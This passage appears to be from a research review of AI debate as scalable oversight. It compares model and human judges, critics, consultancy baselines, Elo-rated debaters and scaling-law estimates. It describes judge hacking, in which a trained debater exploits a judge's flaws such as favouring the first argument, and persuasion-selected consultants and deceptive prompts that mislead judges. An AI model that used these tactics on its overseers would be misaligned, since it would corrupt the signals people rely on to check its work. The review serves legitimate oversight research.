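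The team used 976 competitive programming problems from CodeContests+, with hidden tests to check whether a program works. They also used 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver infers a rule from example grids and must produce the exact output grid. Each judge was weaker than its debaters when solving the tasks alone. The gap was widest for Gemini 3 Flash, which solved 12.5% of the puzzles, while Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5%.

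The measure is macro-F1. Let A be the number of correct solutions the judge accepts, R the number of wrong solutions it rejects, and E its total number of errors. Then:

- F1 for correct solutions is 2A / (2A + E);
- F1 for wrong solutions is 2R / (2R + E);
- macro-F1 is the average of the two, and 1 is a perfect score.

The team preferred macro-F1 to accuracy, which is misleadingly high for a judge that accepts every answer. When the proposer is right 60.8% of the time, such a judge has an accuracy of 60.8% but a macro-F1 of only 0.378.

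The judges' scores below come from the paper and a companion forum post by the same team, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026). The last column shows the critic's own macro-F1 as a classifier of solutions, calculated from its published error rates.

| Debater and judge | Task | Judge sees solution only | Open consultancy | Debate | Critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.906 | 0.90 |
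| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.773 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.833 | 0.86 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.791 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.739 | 0.74 |

Debate beat consultancy by 14 to 16 points in the first three pairings. It made no detectable difference in the last two, though the results don't rule out a gain of up to about 3 to 5 points.

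The gain for the larger Qwen pairing depends partly on the judge's instructions. Elasky and colleagues told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence of its own work and to construct an independent check. Without these instructions, the judge did better in consultancy and about the same in debate, so the gain fell from 14.0 points to 7.3. They treat the lower figure as the robust estimate. They did not rerun the puzzle pairings with simpler instructions, so those gains could be inflated too.

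Extra computation does not seem to explain the gains on code. Adding a second independent consultant did not significantly improve on a single one for the larger Qwen pairing, and it lowered macro-F1 by 5.6 points for the smaller pairing.

### Why false acceptances matter

Converting the published percentages for the Gemini pairing into counts shows where its gain came from.

| Proposer's solution | Consultancy: accepted | Consultancy: rejected | Debate: accepted | Debate: rejected |
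|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (75) | 74 | 1 | 75 | 0 |
| Wrong (45) | 22 | 23 | 10 | 35 |

The judge already accepted nearly every correct solution in consultancy. In debate, the critic led it to reject 12 more wrong ones. If training rewarded accepted solutions, 22 of the 96 rewarded solutions (23%) would be wrong under consultancy, and 10 of 85 (12%) under debate.

As before, a is the chance that the judge accepts a correct answer and b is the chance that it accepts a wrong one. Here a hardly changes, while b falls from 0.49 to 0.22. The proposer's average extra reward for being right, a − b, rises from 0.50 to 0.78.

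On average, raising b weakens this incentive exactly as much as lowering a by the same amount. Elasky and colleagues still consider false acceptances the worse error, because a false acceptance teaches a model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while a false rejection only withholds reward from good work. The risk that a proposer will learn to hack the judge supports their view.

The Opus pairing shows that a critic can also help a judge that tends to reject correct solutions, as Opus 4.5 did when it saw no arguments. Adding the critic's opening statement made it 33 percentage points more likely to accept a correct solution, but also 8.5 points more likely to accept a wrong one.

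### Two conditions for a useful critic

Elasky and colleagues propose that a critic helps when it is better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones and the judge checks what the critic says instead of just summarising it.

The table of scores supports the first condition. In the three pairings that gained, the critic scored 12 to 20 points higher than a judge that saw only the solution. In the other two, it scored about the same or lower. The debater model was better at checking solutions than at producing them in all five pairings, so that alone wasn't enough to produce a gain.

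As a more direct test, the team had another copy of Qwen3.5-122B judge the Qwen3.5-122B debates. Its macro-F1 in consultancy was 0.805, compared with 0.692 for the smaller judge, but its score in debate was almost the same (0.837, compared with 0.833). The gain from debate therefore shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3. With the simpler instructions, the gain was 1.9 points and no longer statistically significant. A critic therefore helps most when the judge would do badly without one.

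For the second condition, the team had Claude Opus read transcripts and record whether the judge had checked anything itself. Among correct verdicts, judges in the three pairings that gained had done so in 91–100% of full debates. The gpt-oss judge checked in 82% of consultancies but only 31% of debates, and the smallest Qwen judge's rate fell from 67% in consultancies to 53% in debates.

One example of useful checking comes from a programming problem that asks for a tree with n nodes in which the sizes of all the subtrees add up to s. The proposer's program ruled out only values of s below n, but the minimum is 2n − 1, because the root's subtree contains all n nodes and each of the other n − 1 subtrees contains at least one. Without a critic, the judge retraced the sample inputs and accepted the program. After the critic pointed out the minimum, the judge tried n = 3 and s = 3, found that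 the smallest possible sum was 5, and rejected the program.

In a gpt-oss debate, the judge ignored an equally helpful critic. The proposer's program printed 4 when n was 0, but the correct output was 1. The critic raised this case, but the judge wrote a table that wrongly gave the program a special rule for n = 0, then accepted the program with 99% confidence. This resembles the logic-puzzle failures that Kenton and colleagues found two years earlier.

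The evidence for the second condition is weaker. Both conditions held in the same three pairings and failed in the same two, so their effects can't be separated, and no person checked the labels that Claude Opus assigned. The judges in the three successful pairings also ended up scoring about the same as their critics. In the companion post, the team writes that the judge's behaviour is "likely just rubber stamping", even though it was told to verify. If so, success depends mostly on a good critic, and a judge that appears to check the critic may mostly be following it.

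Each judge also came from the same company as its critic and usually from the same model family. Mixed pairings are worth testing because of the favouritism Panickssery and colleagues saw, and because related models may share blind spots.

Elasky and colleagues suggest two steps before using debate to label answers. The first is to test, on a small set of questions with known answers, whether the critic classifies solutions better than the judge does alone. The second is to read some transcripts to see whether the judge checks the critic's claims. The first step takes little effort and has reasonable support, but it requires questions with known answers that resemble the questions of interest, and those are hardest to find where supervisors most need help.

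### Rebuttals added nothing

The team also stopped some debates after the critic's opening statement. In the three pairings that gained, macro-F1 was statistically indistinguishable from that of full debates, and the verdicts matched 94–99% of the time. The shorter version cost an estimated $15 for the 120 Gemini puzzles, compared with $59 for full debates.

This agrees with Kenton and colleagues' earlier finding that three rounds were no better than one. The debaters in both studies were prompted models that had not been trained to use a rebuttal. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, later ran an experiment in which it selected proposals for their success with the judge. There, a rebuttal round raised proposer accuracy on programming problems and grid puzzles but lowered it on formal proofs.

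### Is it still debate?

Julian Michael raised two objections in the comments on the companion post. The first was that a critic who can agree is not an adversary. He said the format "just sounds like a scaffolded grader", meaning a judge with some added components. He argued that research on scalable oversight needs to test the adversarial case.

Elasky and colleagues accepted that their format is not adversarial and said they wanted to train models in both a zero-sum game and a mixed game. In the mixed game, rewards and penalties apply when the debaters disagree. If they agree, neither earns anything when the answer is right, and both lose when it is wrong. Penalizing a wrong agreed answer requires someone to recognize that it is wrong, and outside a test with known answers, the weak judge would have to do that.

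Michael's objection limits what the results show about adversarial debate. These critics rarely objected to correct solutions. False objections made up 0.8–1.7% of all cases on the puzzles and 3.0–10.7% on code. A critic rewarded for winning would object to correct solutions too, so the judge would have to recognise bad objections much more often.

The team's figures suggest this would be hard. The Qwen3.5-35B judge had a recall (the share of cases it identified correctly) of 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. The gpt-oss judge's recall fell from 0.90 to 0.56. Critics tend to be wrong on harder questions, which accounts for some of the drop, but the figures give little reason to expect these judges to withstand a critic that argues well for the wrong verdict.

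Michael's second objection, which is correct, was that macro-F1 could favour debate even if neither format helped the judge tell right from wrong. When half of the solutions are correct, a judge who accepts half of them at random scores 0.50, and one who accepts 90% at random scores about 0.40. Consultancy makes judges more inclined to accept solutions, so it would score lower for that reason alone.

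The reply on this point is convincing. For the larger Qwen pairing on code, the team calculated that random verdicts with the same acceptance rates would differ by only about one point, whereas the actual gain was 14. They also recalculated the results using Youden's J, which is zero for any judge that guesses at random, whatever its acceptance rate. J equals a − b, so it is also the average extra reward a proposer earns for being right. On this measure, debate still beat consultancy significantly wherever macro-F1 had shown a gain.

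### An earlier failure and a harder baseline

Three months before the positive results, two members of the team reported mostly negative ones in *Inference-time generative debates on coding and reasoning tasks for scalable oversight* (Elasky and Nakasako, 2026). They compared debate with consultancy under 16 conditions, using GPT-5-nano and Qwen3-4B as judges. Debate was worse in 11 conditions, tied in four and better in one. In the worst case, where each of two GPT-5-mini debaters offered its own program, the judge accepted 90% of wrong programs after a debate, 39% after consultancy and 30% when it saw only the programs.

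The researchers first blamed credulous judges, who saw two confident debaters and concluded that at least one must be right. In the later paper, they blamed the test set, in which many specifications were ambiguous and many tests faulty. For example, one problem required a series of dates that included both endpoints. Both debaters' programs correctly produced ten dates for 1 to 10 January, and the judge accepted them, but the test required nine, so the scoring counted correct judgements as false acceptances.

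Faulty tests can't explain all 11 of debate's losses. Only eight of the 16 conditions used programming problems, so at least three of the losses came from the other eight, which used grid puzzles with exact answers. The judges were also weaker than most of those in the later study, which fits the team's view that debate fails below some level of judging ability.

In June 2026, the team added olympiad-style mathematics to the companion post. Debate beat consultancy for the larger Qwen pairing (0.690 against 0.535) and for gpt-oss (0.746 against 0.682), but not significantly for the smaller Qwen pairing. Across mathematics, code and puzzles, debate had beaten consultancy in five of eight tests.

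The gains in mathematics are smaller when debate is compared with a judge who sees only the solution and hears no arguments. That judge scored 0.641 for the larger Qwen pairing and 0.750 for gpt-oss. Hearing the proposer defend its solution had made these judges worse, so debate's gain over the solution-only judge was about five points for Qwen and nothing for gpt-oss. Across all eight tests, debate beat the solution-only judge by 15 to 19 points in three and by about 5 in one. In three others the two were within a point of each other, and debate was 5 points worse for the smaller Qwen pairing in mathematics. This baseline is also closer to the one that Kenton and colleagues found hard to beat.

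Mathematics graded only on the final answer is a poor setting for a critic, as the team noted in the original version of the post. Models often reached the right answer through nonsensical steps, even on recent olympiad problems collected to rule out memorisation, so a critic could find a real error in the reasoning and still be wrong to reject the answer.

The code and puzzle results are stronger evidence that some model judges can benefit from a critic when both have the same information. This does not hold for all weaker model judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro et al., 2026) used Claude Opus 4.5 as the debater and found no such benefit for its weaker model judges.

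## Human judges and their prior beliefs

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro and colleagues also showed debates to people, whose accuracy did improve. They asked each judge for an opinion before and after the debate. People already believe something about most subjects, so their accuracy after a debate may only reflect what they thought beforehand. Asking beforehand matters little when the question is about a short story hidden from the judge, who starts with almost no opinion.

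Suppose 80% of judges start with the right answer. A debate that changes nobody's mind then gives 80% accuracy, and one that misleads an eighth of those judges still gives 70%, which looks respectable. A direct-answer baseline would reveal the drop. Asking the same people twice also reveals who changed their minds:

accuracy after = accuracy before + share who went from wrong to right − share who went from right to wrong.

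### Contested claims about COVID-19

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested judges on COVID-19, a subject on which many people held strong opinions. They surveyed 650 people in the United States and selected 68 as judges. Half held mainstream views, and half were sceptics who thought that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks did not work. The 121 test claims were narrower than these opinions. For example, one claim was that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks.

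Judges rated a claim true or false, went through three rounds of debate or assigned consultancy, and then rated it again. The debaters and consultants were copies of GPT-4o. They could cite web pages that the judges could not read, some accurate and some misleading. There were 448 sessions of debate and 448 of consultancy.

| Judges | Debate: before → after | Consultancy: before → after |
|---|---|---|
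| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Debate ended 15.2 points ahead of consultancy for mainstream judges and 4.7 points ahead for sceptics, though the difference for sceptics was not significant (p = 0.2). About half of the mainstream advantage came from consultancy making those judges worse. When a consultant argued for a falsehood to a mainstream judge who had started out right, the judge kept the right answer only 39.5% of the time.

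The two groups of judges were about equally accurate at the start, so their general opinions had little to do with whether they judged these specific claims correctly. This makes the study a weaker test of whether debate overcomes false beliefs than readers might expect from its subject.

The study by Rahman and colleagues also has a flaw in how it assigned people to protocols. All 68 judges did consultancy first, and the researchers then picked 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. This selection, along with the judges' practice at the task, probably inflates the ten-point gap between protocols. The rise from 63.2% to 70.1% is more trustworthy because it compares the debate judges with themselves, although careful judges may also benefit more from debate than most people would.

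### Judges who expect the model to be right

Someone supervising a capable model often starts with a different belief, that the model is usually right. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested how this belief affects oversight. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes.

In their first study, 192 people answered questions on law, medicine and Lojban, a constructed language, with help from a chat model. They knew the model was right most of the time, and it had chosen the correct answer to 75% of the questions. Half the participants read the model's arguments for both answers before questioning it. Overall, participants scored 71%, so they would have done better by always accepting the model's original answer.

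Reading both arguments did not significantly raise overall accuracy, but in an unplanned analysis it did help on the questions the model had got wrong. Kenton and colleagues had seen a similar pattern with model judges in open debate.

The second study gave 106 freelancers 48 questions each and about 20 minutes of online research per question. Half the freelancers also received the model's suggestions about what to check in its own answer. The suggestions did not help. Freelancers who received them scored 73%, and the others scored 74%. After their research, both groups had more confidence in the model's answers, even the wrong ones.

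Style can also sway people. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found that manipulative styles of argument moved the verdicts of 369 judges by 8.6 points towards the side using them, whether or not that side was right.

### Unfamiliar science

Carro and colleagues wanted questions on which people held weak beliefs, about half of them false. They chose ten scientific and technological topics, including supersonic aircraft, mirror molecules and exoplanets, and wrote ten pairs of specific statements about each. Their analysis covers 507 people.

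Each person first chose between two general statements, such as that humans have or have not built aircraft that can reliably fly faster than sound. They then chose between two specific statements. In this example, the options were that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, constraining an existing market, or that it funded exploratory research and concluded that such flights were not viable. Someone who doubts that supersonic aircraft exist will tend to pick the second statement, which is false.

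Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated the specific statements for three rounds, with at most 100 words per turn. Each debater had to stay consistent with the matching general belief, so the one defending the false statement had to deny that reliable supersonic aircraft existed. The person then chose again. Assigned consultancy served as the comparison.

The table covers five groups. Two of them later discussed the debate with others, and the figures here are from before that discussion. The last group answered a question about a different subtopic after the debate.

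| Group | People | Before | After | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 20.0% | 22.5% |
| Debate, judged alone | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 20.7% | 4.3% |
| Debate, then discussion with people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% | 16.5% | 5.5% |
| Debate, then discussion with two models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% | 17.1% | 13.3% |
| Debate, then a related question | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% | 20.2% | 12.4% |

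(The groups add up to 493 people, slightly short of the stated total.)

The main result is the rise from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028), but it comes from only 92 people, who happened to start well below chance. The two discussion groups read the same kind of debate and gained 11.0 and 3.8 percentage points, but neither gain was significant. Combining the three groups gives a steadier estimate. Of 324 people, 157 were right before the debate and 190 afterwards, a rise from 48.5% to 58.6%. 58 people switched from wrong to right and 25 from right to wrong, a split very unlikely to arise by chance. Debate probably helped these judges, but by about 10 points instead of 16.

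Consultancy changed even more minds, about equally in both directions. It also raised the judges' average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100, while the average for people who judged a debate alone rose from 58 to 68. The comparison between the protocols is rough because the consultancy group started ten points higher and earned less on average (£11.48 an hour, against £16.93), which may have affected how hard people tried. The final scores differ by nine points, too little to be conclusive with groups this small.

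People's general beliefs still mattered after the debate. Among those who judged alone, people who started with the true general belief went from 61.7% to 70.2% accuracy after debate, while those who started with the false one went from 20.0% to 44.4%, still less than half.

Carro and colleagues conclude that the benefit seems to carry over to related questions, because the last group in the table ended up about as accurate as the people who judged alone. The evidence is thin, because the last group's final accuracy was not significantly above chance and the confidence interval for the difference between the two groups runs from −15 to +13 points.

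An accuracy of 59% is also low for a training signal. If debaters were rewarded on these verdicts, the one defending the false statement would win 41% of the time. The human judges in Khan and colleagues' study reached 88%, but they had verified quotations, whereas these judges could not check anything the debaters said. Keeping only the most confident verdicts would help somewhat. Among people who judged alone or before discussing with others, verdicts given with at least 85 out of 100 confidence were right 75% of the time but made up only 28% of the total.

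Some of the statements may also be at fault. The researchers wrote them without having specialists check them, and a few are arguable. For instance, they counted it as true that 3D printing has made it possible to fabricate human organs, which depends on what counts as an organ.

### The same debates before model judges

The researchers then had eight models each judge the debates, once with no belief supplied and again with a true or false general belief in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. An asterisk marks a significant change.

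| Judge | No belief supplied: before → after | Belief supplied: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% → 90.4%* | 51.5% → 52.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% → 96.0% | 52.5% → 53.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% → 91.3% | 50.3% → 60.1%* |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% → 84.8% | 53.8% → 60.9%* |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% → 78.9% | 52.3% → 50.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.4% → 62.8% | 53.1% → 51.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 68.2% → 58.6% | 63.1% → 43.8%* |
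| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% → 47.5%* | 44.2% → 39.8% |

With no belief supplied, only GPT-5.2 improved significantly (p = 0.044). Claude Sonnet 4 lost 6.3 points, just short of significance (p = 0.068), and lost slightly more under consultancy. Most of the other models changed little or got worse.

The three smallest models did badly mainly because they favoured whichever argument came first. Without a supplied belief, Llama was right 83% of the time when the correct argument came first and 42% when it came second. Claude Sonnet 4 showed no such bias when tested with a supplied belief. An earlier study, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), had found a bias towards the second speaker in debates where the speakers took turns. In the later study, both debaters therefore wrote at the same time, and the researchers showed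 every debate in both orders.

Supplying beliefs lowered most models' initial accuracy to about 50%, which left more room for improvement. Some judges then moved further towards the belief they were given. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 86% to 99% when the belief was true and fell from 17% to 6% when it was false, so its average accuracy barely changed. Gemini 2.5 Pro behaved more like the human judges. Its accuracy with a false belief rose from 4% to 20%, and its overall accuracy rose by 9.8 points.

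That is about the same as the combined human gain of 10 points, and GPT-4o gained 7. The paper's title therefore overstates the contrast. Most model judges showed no comparable gain, but two of the eight came close to the human gain from a similar starting accuracy.

### Panels of judges

If judges make different mistakes, a vote can cancel some of them out. Carro and colleagues tested this by forming 72 groups of three people who had read the same debate and combining the verdicts they had given before any discussion. With majority voting, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. With weighted voting, which counts each vote in proportion to the judge's stated confidence, it rose from 45.8% to 65.3% (p = 0.028 for both).

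Most of that rise comes from the debate, since the "before" figures were also based on votes. The benefit of voting is closer to the difference between a panel's final accuracy and a single person's. Three independent judges who are each right 58.6% of the time would reach a correct majority 62.8% of the time, almost exactly what these groups achieved. Weighting votes by confidence made only two more of the 72 groups correct, which is weak evidence for preferring it to a simple vote.

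Groups of two to four people who discussed a debate online for a few minutes did not become more accurate (63.0% before, 62.2% after), but their confidence rose from 66 to 71.

For model judges, the researchers built panels from copies of Claude Sonnet 4, giving some a true belief and the rest a false one. With three judges, the accuracy of weighted voting rose from 52.5% to 55.3%, which is not a significant change. A larger gain was unlikely because half the panels had a majority with the false belief, and these were right only 15% of the time after the debate, compared with 95% for the others. Copies of one model with the same false belief tend to make the same mistake, so adding more of them does not cancel it out, and panels of seven did no better.

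Requiring the three copies to reach consensus reduced accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0% during discussion. *Judging with Many Minds* (2025) also found that discussion among model judges amplified their biases, mostly in the first round, and that later rounds did not reverse this. Mixed panels are more promising. When Carro and colleagues drew seven judges from five different models and gave them varied personas, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. But these panels' accuracy was 61.3% before the debate, so the whole procedure raised it by only three points. The experiment also can't separate the effect of different models from that of different personas.

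### Models as stand-ins for people

The human and model results differ for several reasons besides how well each kind of judge weighs arguments. Debate could tell people more because they did not already know most of the answers, as the models did when they were not supplied with beliefs. Carro and colleagues favour this explanation, which fits the earlier experiments in which debate helped judges who could not see a text.

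The capability gap between debater and judge also varied. The debater, Claude Opus 4.5, probably knew far more about these topics than the human judges did, but GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash may have been close to its level. The researchers ranked the models by general benchmarks and did not measure the debater's accuracy on these questions.

A belief supplied in a prompt also differs from one a person holds. The published instructions told model judges to take their earlier answer into account and not to rely on general knowledge, but allowed them to change their minds if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model that kept a false belief may therefore have just been following instructions. If the models without supplied beliefs received the same instructions, having to set aside knowledge that had helped them answer correctly could also explain why some of them became less accurate.

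The study therefore can't show that people are inherently better judges of debate than models. It does show that a null result with weak model judges is poor evidence that debate would fail with people. Success with model judges is equally poor evidence that debate would work with people, especially if those judges started with more relevant knowledge.

A model that matches people's average accuracy may still be a poor substitute for them as a judge. In the COVID-19 study, GPT-4o was right in 69.8% of debates and people in 70.1%, but the model agreed with the human verdict only 67.9% of the time. If their errors were unrelated, they would have agreed about 58% of the time, so the model's mistakes were only modestly correlated with people's.

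Giving GPT-4o each judge's demographic details and beliefs did not fix this. Agreement was 66.1%, and accuracy rose to 77–79%, well above that of the people it was imitating. Rahman and colleagues see the higher accuracy as a reason to use such judges for supervision, but it is also a sign that the model failed to imitate how people judge.

Differences between human and model judges matter more in training than in a one-off test, because training can lead to judge hacking, where a debater learns to exploit the judge's flaws. A debater trained with a small model as judge could learn to rely on speaking first if that model favours the first argument, which might not persuade a person. Before replacing human judges with a model, a developer should have both judge the same sample of debates and compare their individual verdicts, especially the wrong ones.

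## Selecting more persuasive debaters without training them

Training rewards debaters for winning, so anyone who plans to use it needs to know how more persuasive debaters affect judges. Training large models is expensive, so several groups have instead made debaters more persuasive by selecting among a model's outputs.

### Best-of-N sampling

Best-of-N sampling draws N outputs from a model, scores them and keeps the highest-scoring one. A larger N makes the selection stronger. The model's weights don't change, but the selected outputs are roughly what it might produce after some training towards that score.

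Both debaters wrote at the same time, so Khan and colleagues had to score each draft before the opponent had replied. They paired the draft with a dummy reply that only asserted that the other answer was right, then asked GPT-4-Turbo to choose between the two answers. The score was the log probability the model gave to the answer the draft defended.

The researchers also had a model criticise a draft so that the debater could revise it. For the same number of model calls, best-of-N produced more persuasive arguments, which suggests that these models were better at recognising a good argument than at writing useful criticism. For GPT-4-Turbo, the gains levelled off at 16 drafts.

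### Measuring persuasiveness with Elo ratings

A debater's persuasiveness is how often it wins, whichever answer it has to defend. Khan and colleagues had each pair of debaters argue both sides of every question and averaged the results, so that neither benefited from getting the easier answers. They then summarised the win rates as Elo ratings, a system from chess. If two debaters have ratings E₁ and E₂, the predicted chance that the first one wins is

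P = 1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400)).

A fitting procedure finds the ratings that best reproduce the observed win rates. Only differences between ratings matter, so Khan and colleagues set Claude 2.1 without selection at zero. On this scale, GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16 has a rating of 141, and GPT-3.5 with best-of-16 has −60. With this 201-point difference, the formula gives GPT-4-Turbo a 76% chance of beating GPT-3.5 (1 / (1 + 10^(−201/400)) ≈ 0.76).

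Calculating these ratings doesn't require knowing the right answers, so developers could use them to improve debaters on questions they can't answer themselves. When the answers are known, experimenters can also treat each debater as two players, one defending correct answers and one defending wrong ones. The difference between the two ratings measures how much the debater benefits from defending the correct answer.

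### The reading-comprehension tournament

Khan and colleagues entered 20 debaters in a tournament on 291 QuALITY questions. They built the debaters from four models, with different amounts of selection and revision. Each debater played four matches against opponents of similar strength, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge.

Debaters were more persuasive when they defended the correct answer, and this advantage was larger for debaters with higher overall ratings. On a separate set of 400 questions, each debater then argued against a copy of itself. The judge was more accurate when the debaters had higher ratings. The same trend appeared with Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5 as judges.

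These two findings are closely related because, when a debater faces its own copy, the judge is right exactly when the side with the correct answer wins. The Elo formula therefore converts the advantage of defending the correct answer into judge accuracy, and a 200-point advantage corresponds to 76%. The second result mainly shows that the advantage carried over to new questions.

The trend is also weaker evidence about selection than it looks, because the underlying model affected persuasiveness more than anything else did. GPT-4-Turbo is better than GPT-3.5 at finding relevant passages and at arguing, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of trying harder to win. Selection may also have worked partly because the selected debaters used more verified quotations on average. That might not help where there is nothing to quote.

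In a smaller test with human judges, verdicts were less accurate when the debaters were weaker, as expected from the tournament. But results were very similar for GPT-3.5 and a Claude 2.1 debater rated 139 points higher. Khan and colleagues took this as a sign that what persuades people differs from what persuades models.

### Why persuasive consultants made the judge worse

In consultancy, by contrast, selecting more persuasive models lowered judge accuracy. Consultants defending wrong answers gained more than those defending right ones. Khan and colleagues suggested that earlier training had already made the models good at arguing for the truth, so selection had more room to improve their arguments for falsehoods.

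Part of the fall follows from arithmetic. Let c be how often the judge believes a consultant who is right, and w how often it believes one who is wrong. If consultants are right half the time, judge accuracy is (c + 1 − w)/2. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael pointed out that the judge in these experiments believed the consultant about 90% of the time. At that rate, accuracy can be at most about 60%, when c = 1 and w = 0.8.

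Debate has no such ceiling, because one debater's gain is the other's loss. The contrast would probably be smaller with a less trusting judge, and Michael's team trained a better-calibrated one for its later experiments.

### Evolving the instructions instead

Another way to improve debaters without training is to select their instructions. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (Reedi, Gaven and colleagues, 2025) started with 35 short prompts in seven styles, including logic, flattery and deception. Copies of a Qwen 2.5 model used these prompts in tournaments of QuALITY debates. After each tournament, the lower-rated half of the prompts in each style was removed, and a model wrote variations on the rest. This continued for 20 generations.

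For the smallest model, with 7 billion parameters, a prompt's Elo rating correlated strongly with judge accuracy on new questions (r = 0.892), but this result comes from runs with only ten questions. It also includes a style called "inept persuasion", for which the researchers deliberately kept the worst prompts. Including very bad debaters can make the correlation look stronger than it is among competent ones.

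Reedi and colleagues also ran the same tournaments with a different goal, rewarding pairs of prompts when the judge reached the right answer. Prompts selected for persuasion usually had a smaller drop in accuracy from the selection questions to new ones than prompts selected for accuracy, and often did at least as well on the new ones. So selecting for wins didn't sacrifice accuracy here, even though it didn't use the correct answers.

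Logical prompts led for most of one run, but deceptive prompts overtook them in the last two generations. A short experiment could easily miss such a late change. Reedi and colleagues concluded that developers shouldn't optimise for persuasion alone.

### A weaker effect outside reading comprehension

Kenton and colleagues (2024) rated five debaters across their nine tasks: Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0, and Gemini Pro 1.5 with and without best-of-4 selection. The debaters wrote only opening arguments, and Gemini Pro 1.5 judged 512 pairings.

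All five debaters did better when defending correct answers. When the article was hidden from the judge, this advantage grew slightly with the debater's rating, and judges were more accurate with stronger debaters. On text tasks where the judge saw everything, the advantage showed no clear trend with rating, and both ratings and judge accuracy varied less between debaters.

Kenton and colleagues' comparison of Gemini Pro 1.5 with and without selection is more informative about training, because the underlying model stays the same. Best-of-4 selection raised the model's rating but did not significantly raise judge accuracy. They called this a mildly negative sign for training by debate.

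However, the debater model compared the four drafts and picked the most persuasive, whereas Khan and colleagues chose from up to 32 drafts using the judge model's probabilities. Four drafts may also be too few for a visible effect. The two studies' ratings aren't comparable because the later paper's formula divides by 500 instead of 400.

### When the judge falls further behind

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) varied the ability of both judges and debaters in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. They rated each model separately as a judge and as a debater, and compared these ratings with its general rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for one of two chatbots' replies. The debates used 20 questions from each of four datasets.

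On TruthfulQA, models with higher general ratings were better judges, but as debaters they were no better at leading judges to the wrong answer. Two other datasets showed a similar pattern, and on BoolQ neither rating changed much. This is encouraging because it suggests that better judges can keep up with better debaters. The results don't support the idea that stronger debaters make a given judge more accurate, although a test with 20 questions could easily miss a modest effect.

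The team then used the fitted trends to estimate how well a weak model could oversee a much stronger one, either directly or through a chain in which each model oversees a slightly stronger one. Every step has to succeed. The estimated chance of success generally fell as the gap in general ratings grew. At a gap of 400 points, where people would prefer the stronger model's reply about 91% of the time, the estimated chance was 51.7% for debate and between 9.4% and 13.5% for three other oversight games, including one about finding hidden flaws in code.

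Debate looks much safer than the other games only because a judge who guesses is right half the time. An estimate of 51.7% means that debate barely helps the judge. The estimate is also an extrapolation, because the models in the study spanned only 274 points. The study suggests that a judge can fall too far behind the debaters to benefit, which agrees with how Gemma 7B performed in the experiments of Kenton and colleagues, but it doesn't establish how far behind that is.

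### Selecting the answer as well as the argument

All of these studies assigned debaters their answers and measured judge accuracy. In 2026, Arcadia Alignment used selection to study proposer accuracy, which is what training is meant to improve. Its proposers wrote their own solutions, and its critics had to argue that a solution was wrong even when it was correct. This made the critics adversaries, unlike those used by Elasky and colleagues, who could agree with the proposer.

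The procedure for each question was as follows.

1. A model writes 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and, in the longest version, 20 rebuttals to each critique.
2. A weak judge reads each complete exchange and gives a probability that the solution is correct.
3. For each critique, selection favours the rebuttals that most raise this probability.
4. For each solution, selection favours the critiques that most lower it, given those rebuttals.
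5. Selection then favours the solutions that keep the highest scores after this criticism.
6. The experimenters check how often the selected solutions are actually correct.

Working backwards this way imitates a game in which each player anticipates the next player's best reply. It also lets the experimenters change the strength of selection for each player separately. Each question requires about 52,500 calls to the debater model, which costs about $500 with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

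The experimenters don't have to draw new samples for every strength of selection, because they can calculate the result from the existing pool. Suppose the pool holds N solutions, and best-of-n draws n of them at random, with repeats allowed, and keeps the one with the highest score. The chance that it keeps the solution ranked k-th from the bottom is

(k/N)ⁿ − ((k − 1)/N)ⁿ.

The first term is the chance that no draw ranks above that solution, and the second removes the cases where every draw ranks below it. With four solutions and two draws, the chances of selection from worst to best are 1/16, 3/16, 5/16 and 7/16.

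The following example uses invented scores to show how selection can go wrong and how a critic can help.

| Solution | Correct? | Score without critic | Chance of selection | Score after critique | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | 0.9 | 7/16 | 0.2 | 3/16 |
| B | Yes | 0.8 | 5/16 | 0.7 | 7/16 |
| C | No | 0.5 | 3/16 | 0.1 | 1/16 |
| D | Yes | 0.4 | 1/16 | 0.3 | 5/16 |

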